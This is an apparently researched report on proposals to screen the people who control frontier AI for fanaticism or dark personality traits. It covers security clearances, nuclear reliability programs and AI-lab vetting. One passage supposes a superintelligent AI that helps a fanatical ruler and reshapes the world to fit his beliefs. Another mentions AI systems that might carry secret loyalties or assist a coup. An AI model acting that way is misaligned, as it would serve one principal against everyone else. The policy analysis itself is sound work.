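# Screening for fanaticism among those seeking control of advanced AI

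## What fanaticism means here and who controls frontier AI

Screening for fanaticism is a proposed safeguard for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It would involve assessing the people who direct these systems, or who want to, and keeping fanatics out of those positions. Similar safeguards already exist in other areas. Governments vet officials before letting them see secrets, bank regulators assess whether executives are fit to run a bank, and some countries bar people who took part in a rebellion from holding office. The stakes are higher with frontier AI because whoever directs it might gain power that nobody could later take back.

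Some opponents of screening believe that nobody should lose a job or an office over beliefs. Others expect the screeners to use the test against their political enemies. Still others would rather divide control of AI among many people, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one person's character. To judge the proposal and these objections, readers need to know what a fanatic is and which people are in a position to do the harm.

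### The fanatical triad

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is the fullest recent account of the danger. David Althaus and co-authors, including Clare Harris, posted this long essay in February 2026 to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites whose readers discuss AI risk. They define fanaticism as a way of holding an ideology, whatever the ideology is. (Philosophers also use the word for something different, chasing tiny chances of enormous payoffs.) It has three components, which they call the fanatical triad.

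One feature of fanaticism is absolute certainty. The fanatic believes that some authority, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, cannot be wrong, and regards doubt as wicked. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that Angkar, its ruling organization, "cannot make mistakes".

Fanatics also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and they tend to count more and more people as "them". ISIS, the jihadist group that tried to found a caliphate in Iraq and Syria, murdered fellow Muslims it judged not pious enough.

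The last is a readiness to use any means. Fanatics who see history as a final war between good and evil feel less bound by the ordinary rules against killing and lying, and some come to see cruelty as a virtue. In 1918 the Bolshevik newspaper *Krasnaya Gazeta* promised to kill the revolution's enemies "in scores of hundreds" and called for floods of bourgeois blood.

Each component is a matter of degree, and a person can be high on one and low on another. Althaus and co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi" who lacks absolute certainty and so might change his mind. Someone who is certain and full of hatred but will not hurt anybody is also much less of a threat. The most dangerous form combines high levels of all three components. Mild forms are close to human nature, since most people are overconfident and favor their own side. Fanaticism has no natural threshold, so a screening body would have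 to choose one. Althaus and co-authors' rough estimate that 6 to 12 percent of humanity qualifies depends heavily on the threshold they chose.

Belonging to a fanatical movement does not make someone a fanatic. Some members conform under pressure, and others are cynical opportunists. The authors suspect that most members of the Chinese Communist Party are careerists, citing a Pew analysis in which 40 percent of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. Many real fanatics also reform eventually. Screening by membership would therefore flag many careerists and miss fanatics who never joined a movement.

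### Extremism, conviction and malevolence

The closest concept to fanaticism is extremism, but scholars usually reserve that word for anti-establishment movements at the edge of society. Althaus and co-authors chose "fanaticism" partly because they also fear ideologies that become mainstream and take over the state. The term suits AI because people who run leading AI companies or defense ministries are part of the establishment.

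Strong moral conviction is harder to separate from fanaticism. The essay's example of the difference is Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. King is a clear case, but the essay also cites research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that stronger moral conviction goes with less tolerance and less cooperation, and it traces much of the danger to convictions that are too strong. It describes the fanatic as lacking humility, moderation, concern for people who disagree, and any limit on what the cause may justify. A screener would have to look for signs that these are missing, because strength of feeling alone would flag many campaigners and clergy.

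Malevolence means high levels of the dark personality traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate), psychopathy and sadism. The serial killer Ted Bundy, for example, was malevolent but not an ideological fanatic. Many fanatics act from sincere moral belief and would die for their cause, which self-centered people rarely want to do. Many people with dark traits wish they did not have them, while fanatics are more likely to approve of their own desires.

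Fanaticism and malevolence tend to occur together in leaders. Althaus and co-authors say that the heads of fanatical movements almost always show strong dark traits, and give Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot as examples. They suggest that narcissism helps drive such people to invent an ideology or repackage an old one, and that psychopathy and Machiavellianism make them ruthless enough to lead the movement. The ideology then attracts millions of followers too devoted to notice their leader's character. A personality test for malevolence might therefore catch some fanatical leaders. It would be worse at catching selfless believers, who could be engineers as easily as heads of state.

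### The historical record

The argument for worrying about fanatics in particular starts with the death tolls of past mass violence. Althaus and co-authors count 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed 266 million people, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 percent. Althaus and co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, meaning at least one of the handful of most important causes. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Stalin and Mao. The two exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War.

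They also sorted the larger events, those with more than 500,000 deaths, by motive and type of government. Fanatical actors account for 174 million of the 253 million deaths in these events, or 69 percent. Non-fanatical actors account for 16 percent, and democracies for less than 3 percent. Almost 80 percent of the deaths caused by fanatics occurred under totalitarian regimes. The authors argue that this doesn't make totalitarian government the real cause, because fanatics tend to create such governments. Someone who thinks a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil can hardly grant it equal rights.

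These figures depend on several judgment calls, most of which the authors acknowledge. They say they are not historians. They count the Second World War as three entries. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another nineteenth-century Chinese war) and the Congo, they include deaths from disease and hunger because the records do not separate these deaths cleanly. They exclude the Atlantic and Arab slave trades because most of the deaths came before 1800. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven.

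The most important judgment call is to count only intentional killing. This includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, which the authors think Stalin deliberately made worse, but excludes the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million deaths) and the famines of British India (another 25 to 30 million). Adding just these two excluded groups would lower the fanatical share from 69 to about 56 percent, or to about 65 percent if the Great Leap famine is blamed on fanaticism.

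Althaus blames intentional mass killing on fanaticism. When readers suspected circular reasoning, he replied that people also kill intentionally for land, resources or personal glory, so a list of intentional killings would not necessarily be a list of killings by fanatics. That is true, but deliberate mass killing is also where one would most expect to find ideology. His better defense is that if technology ends hunger and disease, the remaining harm will be what powerful people want to do.

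One commenter on the essay argued that conquest is a constant of history and only sometimes accompanied by ideology. The Mongols, for example, built their empire without thinking their victims evil. In the commenter's view, imbalances of power allow atrocities, so the remedy is to spread power out. The authors replied that preventing eight of the ten worst atrocities would still be worth a great deal, and that someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to want the conquered to suffer endlessly.

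The essay's most useful claim for screening is that Hitler, Lenin and Mao all publicly showed the triad years before they held power. Hitler set it out in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, and Lenin was calling for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. But this evidence comes from looking back at famous tyrants. To know how well such writings predict violence, one would also need to count the people who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and the atrocity data don't include them. We therefore can't use the data to estimate how likely a given fanatic is to kill, even though they show that fanatics did much of the worst killing.

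### Why obedient AI does not solve the problem

Hitler and Stalin needed a state and many people willing to carry out orders. Althaus and co-authors fear that AI will remove that requirement, so that one fanatic or a small group could do enormous harm without a government's backing, or could use AI to stage a coup.

Much work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means building systems that do what their principal, the person giving the instructions, wants. This guards against a system that pursues goals of its own, but it makes matters worse if the principal is a fanatic, because the system will do what the fanatic wants. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, said in a 2023 interview that he found a world of very capable AIs doing exactly what humans want "very scary", because some humans seriously intend nasty things. Althaus quotes the interview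 in an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*.

A common hope is that the AI could do what its principal would want after learning more and thinking longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky called an early version of this idea "coherent extrapolated volition", and others have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity as a whole deliberates before doing anything irreversible. Both ideas assume that people want their mistakes corrected, but a fanatic may not. Many religious zealots would say they want to become more devout, and would regard openness to new evidence as a spiritual failing.

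The essay imagines a ruler of a theocracy who gets hold of superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests might spare him that and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

Yudkowsky once suggested, more hopefully, that terrorists clever enough to build an aligned superintelligence might need enough humility along the way that they would choose to include the whole world's values. Althaus and co-authors reply that the terrorists could steal the technology or adapt what others had built. Their reply is convincing. The Soviet Union, for example, built nuclear weapons with the help of stolen designs and did not become wiser in the process.

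This is all conjecture about minds and machines nobody has observed, and some evidence points the other way. The authors accept that many fanatics are capable of reform. They also cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), in which conversations with GPT-4 lastingly weakened conspiracy beliefs, even among strong believers. But those participants had agreed to the conversation, while someone in charge of an AI system can end it or order a model that never starts it. Reflection might change a fanatic's aims, but it would be unwise to count on it.

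Another option is to align AI with written principles that hold no matter who gives the orders. That could help a good deal if sensible people choose the principles, but that choice still depends on who is in charge.

### Who the controllers are

In this report, a controller is anyone whose decisions can direct frontier AI. Several kinds of people qualify, and they get their positions in very different ways. The arrangements below are typical of American companies and democratic governments.

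| Controller | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with voting control | Nobody: they founded the company or bought the shares | Nobody, short of a sale or a government or court order |
| Board members | Shareholders, or a nonprofit or trust with special rights | Usually the same body |
| Chief executives | The board | The board |
| Other executives | The chief executive | The chief executive |
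| Heads of government | Voters or parliament | Voters or the legislature |
| Ministers, agency heads and military commanders | The head of government, often with the legislature's consent | Usually the head of government |
| Staff who can reach model weights or training | Their managers | Their managers |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies them can run the system elsewhere, which is why the table includes a mid-level engineer.

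Formal powers don't always show who controls a company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can replace the board that could in theory dismiss him. OpenAI's board did dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Some companies have tried to create a check that is independent of their investors. Anthropic gave the right to elect part of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. In China the Communist Party controls senior state appointments, so whoever did any screening there would answer to the party.

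The table leaves out two groups: the rulers of fanatical states, and thieves, including spies who steal weights on a regime's behalf. Althaus and co-authors regard only three authoritarian governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. The three countries together produce about 0.5 percent of the world's output, and Althaus and co-authors think such regimes have almost no chance of catching up in AI. As for theft, vetting employees may stop an inside accomplice, but it doesn't cover hackers abroad. The people screening could plausibly reach are those who rise within the companies and governments already leading in AI.

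### What a screening scheme has to settle

The hardest choice is whom to screen, because the people who are easiest to screen tend to have the least power. A company can already test its engineers, but no one hires a founder, so screening one requires a law that lets some authority withhold a license or force a sale of shares. Screening a head of government requires overruling voters or asking them to consider the results.

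A check before appointment is the least disruptive, since nobody yet has a position to lose, but people may change afterward. Althaus and co-authors suggest that some Nazi party members began with moderate prejudices and drifted toward the party line as their careers came to depend on it. A scheme could repeat the check every few years, or reopen it after an event such as a threat or a lie to the board.

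Screening can use a belief test, which covers what a person thinks or which movement they belong to, or a conduct test, which covers what they have done, such as violence, deceit or breach of duty. Hitler would have failed either one. He tried to seize power in Munich by force in November 1923, and a court convicted him of treason the following spring, so a lasting bar on people with such a record would have stopped him without any inquiry into his opinions. After the coup failed, he reluctantly decided that his party would have to enter parliament. A fanatic who is patient from the start leaves no such record, and can also learn to give moderate answers to a questionnaire. Both kinds of test are therefore open to gaming, which means passing a test without having the quality it is meant to detect.

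Somebody must also decide who passes, whether the company, a regulator, a court, a legislature or a panel set up for the purpose. A faction might capture any of these bodies and use it for its own ends, and the damage would be greater if the body may judge beliefs. Finally, the result can be binding, so that anyone who fails is kept out, or advisory, so that it goes to a board, a minister or the public, who may ignore it. A false positive, a non-fanatic wrongly flagged, does more harm when the result is binding, because that person loses a career, whereas under an advisory scheme they can still argue their case. A false negative, a fanatic whom the test passes, does harm under either arrangement, and passing may make that person seem more trustworthy.

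Althaus and co-authors are alarmed about fanatics but discuss screening only in a footnote. Ideally, they write, leading AI companies would screen their employees and governments would screen the relevant officials. They doubt this will happen, because existing measures of malevolence are nearly useless for screening, better ones would take too long to build, and companies and the US government would be unlikely to turn down strong candidates over a poor score. They think screening might be possible only for raters, the people who grade an AI model's answers during training.

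## The case for testing the psychology of leaders

Althaus was more hopeful about tests six years before the fanaticism essay. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) called for "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, which a clever liar could not easily beat. Governments and companies could use them to screen heads of government, chief executives and others with great influence. The tests would look for very high levels of the dark traits. Many people flatter their bosses or enjoy a political rival's embarrassment, but few would enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to secure their own position.

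Such people may be more common at the top than elsewhere, because narcissism and Machiavellianism often bring a hunger for power and fame. Stalin repeatedly turned on his comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore rose within fairly autocratic systems but did far less harm, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign that a ruler's character matters. They fear that advanced AI could let someone like Stalin rule forever.

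They admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to war, corruption and similar dangers is "fairly weak". Judging the personality of the dead is uncertain, and historians who already know what a ruler did may attribute traits that fit those actions. Their case rests more on how much damage one such person could do.

### Why suspicion is not enough

On this view, the most dangerous people are good at hiding what they are. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from prisoners and patients. Someone equally cold but with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and will probably never be convicted.

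The total score on a common scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, could mislead people who screen leaders. Some of its 20 items cover cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, while others cover impulsiveness, quick anger and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because the less impulsive person can plan for years while posing as a selfless public servant. Yet the person who scores high on both would get the higher total.

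Experienced politicians have misjudged such people at close range. Truman came away from meeting Stalin with the impression that he would stand by his agreements. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, and that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. (Remarks like these may have been diplomacy.)

Many others did suspect the dictators but had little to act on. Without objective evidence, calling a politician a psychopath sounds like slander and can endanger the accuser. Partisans also tend to think their opponents wicked and their own leaders good, so another accusation changes few minds.

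A trusted test is supposed to break this deadlock by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose all seven directors of a company privately believe that the chief executive is dangerous. They have the votes to remove the chief executive, but each keeps quiet for fear of standing alone. If they all see the same test result and trust it, each can expect the others' support. Althaus and Baumann believe that such a test would have "significantly reduced" the chance of Hitler, Stalin or Mao rising to power. They compare it to experiments, which settle disputes between scientists.

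Althaus and Baumann attach three demanding conditions: the test must be valid, people must widely trust it, and there must be a strong norm of using it on political leaders. Hitler's followers in 1932 would probably have dismissed a failing score as an enemy's trick. Althaus and Baumann themselves note that most Russians and Chinese think highly of Stalin and Mao, and that some voters may want a leader with dark traits.

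Even insiders who know a leader's faults may not mind them. In a note dictated in January 1923, Lenin called Stalin too rude and urged the party to find another general secretary. Delegates to the party congress heard the note in May 1924, after Lenin's death, but the leadership kept Stalin, partly because his colleagues wanted his help against Trotsky. A supporter of testing could fairly reply that an objective measure would replace evidence like a sick man's opinion of a colleague. But the episode shows that common knowledge of a leader's faults leads to his removal only when the people who decide want him gone. Company boards may not want that either, because psychopathy and narcissism can help in negotiations and in winning public approval. Althaus and Baumann give this as one reason why so few institutions have asked for such tests.

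### Which measures might work

Most existing measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and an intelligent person can lie in both. One alternative is to ask people who have worked with the candidate, as companies do in "360-degree" reviews, which collect ratings from superiors, colleagues and subordinates. These ratings are harder to fake than a self-description, but a charming manipulator may have fooled the raters or may bribe them.

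Investigators could also look into a candidate's past. Applicants for top-secret clearance in the United States already accept interviews with their former spouses and neighbors, a review of their psychiatric records and sometimes a lie-detector test. Few people would accept this for a routine job. Althaus and Baumann take the clearance system as evidence that people tolerate intrusion when enough is at stake, and they suggest that a malevolence test could be used in a similar way in hiring.

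Their most ambitious idea is to measure the body's responses directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain. A tester could show the candidate images of people or animals in pain and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. But to build such a detector, researchers need known examples of malevolent people. The easiest to find are diagnosed psychopaths, so the detector might learn to recognize the kind of person who gets caught. Scanners cost $300,000 to $3 million each, a modest sum for a government choosing its defense minister but a burden for wider use.

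None of this is ready, and Althaus and Baumann say they have not investigated the brain measures in detail. They are asking for research before any screening.

### What could go wrong

Althaus and Baumann concede that a government might falsely brand its opponents as psychopaths, that a test would produce both false positives and false negatives, and that it might normalize personality testing in ordinary jobs. Some people would call it unfair to judge anyone by innate traits instead of behavior. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers and universities already select for intelligence, which is also partly innate.

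Althaus and Baumann say little about political misuse beyond noting that all technologies can be misused. This dismisses the problem too quickly, because their own argument implies a greater danger. The more the public trusts a test, the more a faction gains by rigging it. People pay little attention when a president calls a rival a psychopath, but a certificate from a respected institute could end the rival's career. Althaus and Baumann recognize this kind of danger in their discussion of embryo selection, where they warn that a regime might try to breed out rebelliousness under the label of "antisocial tendencies".

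They do not think everyone has to adopt the tests. A few companies or government departments could start, and candidates for powerful posts have their own reasons to prove they can be trusted. If a good test existed, refusing to take it would begin to look suspicious.

### From the idea to the hiring process

*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (Harris, 2024) works out how institutions might use measures of malevolence. (X-risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and s-risks involve suffering on an astronomical scale.) Those tested would include political candidates, civil servants and AI lab staff. Jamie Harris, who runs a talent-search organization, offered the post as an "initial braindump" and seemed more optimistic about the idea than anyone else in those conversations.

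A political party could test people before letting them run for office, before offering them a ministry, and again before re-election or after worrying behavior. The equivalent points in a company would be hiring, promotion to the top team and the annual review. Harris is most hopeful about the earliest stages, since it is easier to reject an applicant than to fire an employee. But the public expects more of a prime minister than of a local councillor, so people may accept a test more readily when the job carries more power.

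Testing people early in their careers at an AI company would mostly cover those with little power, but the results could still be useful later. Althaus and Baumann describe dark traits as fairly stable over a lifetime, so a board could use a test taken at age 25 to learn something about the same person at 50.

Harris expects advisory tests to come first, as a stepping stone to binding thresholds. In a footnote, the post quotes Saulius Simcikas's idea for a law requiring candidates to take the test before an election and publish the results, leaving the decision to voters. The common-knowledge argument applies only to published results, because a score that only a hiring manager sees may keep one person out of a job but doesn't help worried colleagues act together.

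The first trials would take place where mistakes do less damage, in smaller AI companies before frontier labs and in back-office policy jobs before public ones. Harris also suggests trials in the organizations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These organizations attract impostors because they give money and prestige to people who claim to be altruists, and their reputations suffer especially when one of their own behaves badly. Early users would create demand for better tests, which would attract more users. Recruitment firms might eventually sell the tests at a profit.

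Such trials could show whether staff will put up with being tested, but they would provide less evidence about whether the test works. A small charity may employ nobody who is highly malevolent, and its applicants have much less to gain from cheating than someone who wants to run a frontier lab.

Harris answers doubts about the quality of the tests by saying that noisy screening is probably better than none, and that institutions already screen for character in an "indirect and disorganised" way. American agencies widely use lie detectors, even though the devices are unreliable and several court rulings have gone against them. Their use is a precedent for testing, but it also shows that institutions will adopt a poor test and keep using it.

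William McAuliffe, who had studied the measurement of antisocial traits for a doctorate, objected to the claim that the field is neglected and so full of easy gains. He commented under the post that several branches of psychology already work on malevolence and on faking in tests. Another commenter, Clare Diane Harris, agreed that this is largely true of questionnaires but thought that measures nobody can fake remain neglected. She added that leaders of organizations building transformative AI should arguably undergo checks at least as rigorous as those for a security clearance.

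### Proposals for AI executives

The most direct proposal for AI is *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by dark personalities*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD that was online by April 2024. It compares AI to weapons of mass destruction and includes a psychological fitness test in the spirit of the US military's assessments of people it trusts with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. IMD claims that the test's first three sections alone would rule out chief executives with dark personalities. The stakes are comparable, but a founder with voting control has no superiors who can order a test and act on the result, as an officer who handles nuclear weapons does.

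*Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, mentions making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies. It gives no plan for doing this, and the group knows of very little work on the subject.

There seems to be no published proposal from 2025 or 2026 to test AI executives psychologically. The closest one from those years is about politicians. The blog post *They’re performed for high-responsibility civilian and military roles* (Positive Peace Edits, 2025) asks why political leaders don't undergo the psychological assessments that people in other responsible jobs do. It discusses judging leaders from their history, professional activities and public statements, and acknowledges that this is not a clinical diagnosis. This kind of assessment doesn't require consent, so it would be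 useful with a founder who refuses to be tested. But it covers only what the person chose to do or say in public, which is a serious weakness if dangerous people are good at hiding what makes them dangerous.

### When the target is a fanatic

All these proposals are for detecting malevolence. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann granted that fanatical ideologies had plausibly shaped history much more than leaders' personalities. They still chose to work on personality, partly because tens of millions of people were already fighting dangerous ideologies.

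They also expected the two problems to overlap, since several studies link dark traits to extremism and support for political violence. They suspected that the traits mostly come first, because personality is harder to change than belief. How much harm a doctrine does can also depend on the leader. Khrushchev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but caused far less suffering. If that is right, a malevolence test would stop some of the worst fanatical leaders without asking anyone about politics.

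A test for dark traits would not stop a fanatic who is sincere and unselfish. Psychologists count egoism as part of the common core of these traits, but someone who would die for the cause can truthfully deny using people for personal gain, and friends can truthfully describe that person as generous. Making the test impossible to cheat would not help, because this person would already be answering honestly.

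Brain measures might fail in the same way. A sadist may show pleasure at the sight of suffering and a psychopath may show no reaction, but a sincere fanatic may be as upset as anyone else and have learned to treat that feeling as weakness. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes the Bolsheviks of *Krasnaya Gazeta*, who wrote in 1918, "We will make our hearts cruel, hard, and immovable." They would not have needed to promise this if they had felt no mercy. In a forum note written before the fanaticism essay, Althaus drew the same contrast between sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, and fanatics, who may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good.

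A survey by Althaus and co-authors suggests that sadism and support for eternal punishment are only loosely related. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their quality checks. Participants were asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Agreement correlated with scores on a short sadism scale at only 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that figure suggests that sadism accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in how people ranked on the question. Several items meant to capture fanaticism, such as the belief that some sources of knowledge are always correct and should never be doubted, had similar or slightly higher correlations with agreement, from 0.26 to 0.37. These were quick online answers to a strange hypothetical, and the authors warn against reading them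 as real intentions. Still, an employer who screened out sadists would probably let through many people who like the idea of eternal torture.

The common-knowledge argument is also weaker for fanaticism. Hitler published his beliefs years before he took office, so his opponents didn't need a test to discover them, and his followers shared them. A test would be more useful for detecting a fanatic who keeps quiet about his beliefs, but it would have to be repeated because convictions can change much faster than dark traits. Someone who passes at 25 may join a fanatical movement at 30.

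A test could instead look for the fanatical triad directly, by asking whether any authority is infallible or which people deserve to suffer. But that would be a belief test, open to the same objections as any other belief test.

By 2026 Althaus had moved away from testing leaders, and the main text of the fanaticism essay does not propose it. Althaus and co-authors put more hope in compute governance (monitoring and restricting access to the computing power that advanced AI requires) and information security (protecting model weights from theft). They also want safeguards against coups, such as training AI systems to refuse to help with one and checking them for secret loyalties. These measures can work without anyone judging a leader's character.

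The essay keeps the idea of screening raters from 2020, when Althaus and Baumann imagined a single person or a small jury guiding an AI system's development, with enormous influence over the future. Companies today usually divide the work among many raters, each with little influence, and screening raters would not cover the executives who decide what the raters should reward.

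## The case for vetting people by record, ties and access

A clever liar can beat any personality test built so far, but governments have decades of practice in deciding whom to trust with secrets. They check a person's record, look for ties that a foreign power could exploit, and investigate more thoroughly when the person could do more harm. Some lawyers and security specialists want AI companies to vet staff who can reach model weights in much the same way. They are mostly concerned with spies and thieves, but the idea should also interest people who worry about fanatics, because governments already do this kind of screening on a large scale, under written rules that mostly concern what people have done and whom they deal with.

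### How a US clearance works

RAND, a research institute, lists six steps in the American security clearance process. An agency must first make a conditional job offer and, if the job involves secrets, sponsor the applicant, because people cannot apply on their own. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests, and may have to give fingerprints. After an initial check, which can lead to an interim clearance, investigators look into the applicant's background and may hold an interview. An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance, and those who pass enter continuous vetting.

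Background checks are getting faster. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" within a case and pass the results to a human, according to an agency official quoted in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Adjudicators follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. The Department of Energy (2017), which clears people for nuclear secrets, also adopted them. Most of the thirteen guidelines concern ordinary weaknesses and entanglements, such as foreign relatives, debt, drinking, drugs, crime and carelessness with protected information. The adjudicator weighs everything together, including how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time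 and whether they have changed since. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide in favor of national security.

The guideline on allegiance to the United States comes closest to covering fanaticism. It starts with a disclaimer: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Applicants may fail for taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating "any act of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism, or sedition against the United States". "Association or sympathy" with people who attempt such acts also counts against them. So does association or sympathy with groups that use or advocate violence or other illegal means for ends such as overthrowing or influencing a government, taking revenge on it, or stopping other people from exercising their rights. Applicants can answer that they didn't know what the group was planning and left when they found out,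 that they were briefly curious, or that it happened long ago.

The guideline mostly tests conduct, but the word "sympathy" adds a narrow test of belief. It covers only one of the three components of fanaticism, the readiness to use any means. Someone who believes that a party can never be wrong and that half of humanity is evil could still pass by avoiding violence, other illegal acts, and the groups that favor them.

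Adjudicators seldom use the allegiance guideline. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, had seen it used only once, although the lawyer's office represents hundreds of clearance holders and applicants a year. Most of what people would think of as disloyalty falls under the separate guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference (Henderson 2019). Perhaps few extremists apply for jobs that require a clearance, or adjudicators find easier grounds for refusing them. Either way, there is little evidence of how well the guideline identifies fanatics.

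Agencies used to reinvestigate cleared staff only every five or ten years. They are now moving to continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking criminal, financial and other records. *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, an article MacGlashing wrote for a software vendor, calls this one of the biggest changes in the field for decades. Continuous vetting partly addresses the worry that people may change after they pass, although these records will show new debts more readily than new beliefs.

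Someone who is turned down can usually get the reasons in writing, reply to them and ask for a review. The agency makes the final decision, and courts rarely question its judgment. Adjudicators are not allowed to count mental health counseling alone against someone, or to refuse a person based solely on an examiner's reading of a lie-detector test. These protections matter because governments have used loyalty checks against political opponents.

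### Reliability programs for nuclear work

People who handle nuclear weapons or weapons-grade material face closer supervision. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program considers only people who already hold a clearance. Supervisors, medical staff and security officials review each participant's fitness for the work every year, and participants must take random drug and alcohol tests. The armed forces run a similar program, which IMD used as the model for the fitness test it proposed for AI executives.

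A supervisor with good reason to doubt a worker's reliability takes that person off sensitive duties at once, before any inquiry. If the suspicion proves wrong, the worker has lost only some weeks in the job. AI companies could likewise cut off an engineer's access to model weights within minutes and investigate later.

But supervisors mostly notice drunkenness, strain, carelessness and odd behavior, so a fanatic who sleeps well and works hard would look to them like a good employee.

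### What the AI companies do now

AI companies have begun building their own versions of this, mainly because they fear foreign spies. Constantin (2026), citing the Financial Times in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. The company says it vets personnel strictly, and it has warned investors about job applicants with false identities. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with nine in all of 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025.

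In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that this contact had tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that employees had complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects. OpenAI says it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. A rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts is meant for cases like this one, but it depends on the employee's honesty. Limiting what each engineer can see works even if vetting has failed.

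A private company can't search intelligence files, so government help could significantly improve its vetting. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but a company can decline, and an agency can offer something else, such as intelligence about threats. The deadline fell in early October, and the government doesn't appear to have announced any vetting help since then, though agencies could easily provide it without saying so.

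### Matching the check to the access

Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how companies might use such help. Under US export law, a company in the United States that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as exporting it to the employee's home country. Defense contractors and chip makers have dealt with this rule for decades by writing plans that state which employees may see which technology. The article recommends that AI companies do the same.

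Under this proposal, the depth of vetting depends on what a person can access. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking, would answer questions about travel, contacts and business ties abroad. The few who could move raw model weights or turn off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4. The article's examples of these criteria are foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, none of which would flag an American extremist with no foreign ties or debts.

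A second scheme covers all staff, whatever their nationality. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI company could defend against the world's most capable spy agencies. The document is a first draft, and its contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical security systems. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire but limited to sources that a private company may lawfully use.

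The company repeats the check every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring turns up a warning sign. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. The highest level is for staff who look after the model weights, and some restrictions still apply to these staff after they leave.

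Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough on its own. They suggest that the government may have to help, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also require two authorized people to approve any critical operation on a protected model. This adds a limited division of power to the vetting scheme, so that a fanatic whom the vetting missed couldn't carry out such an operation alone.

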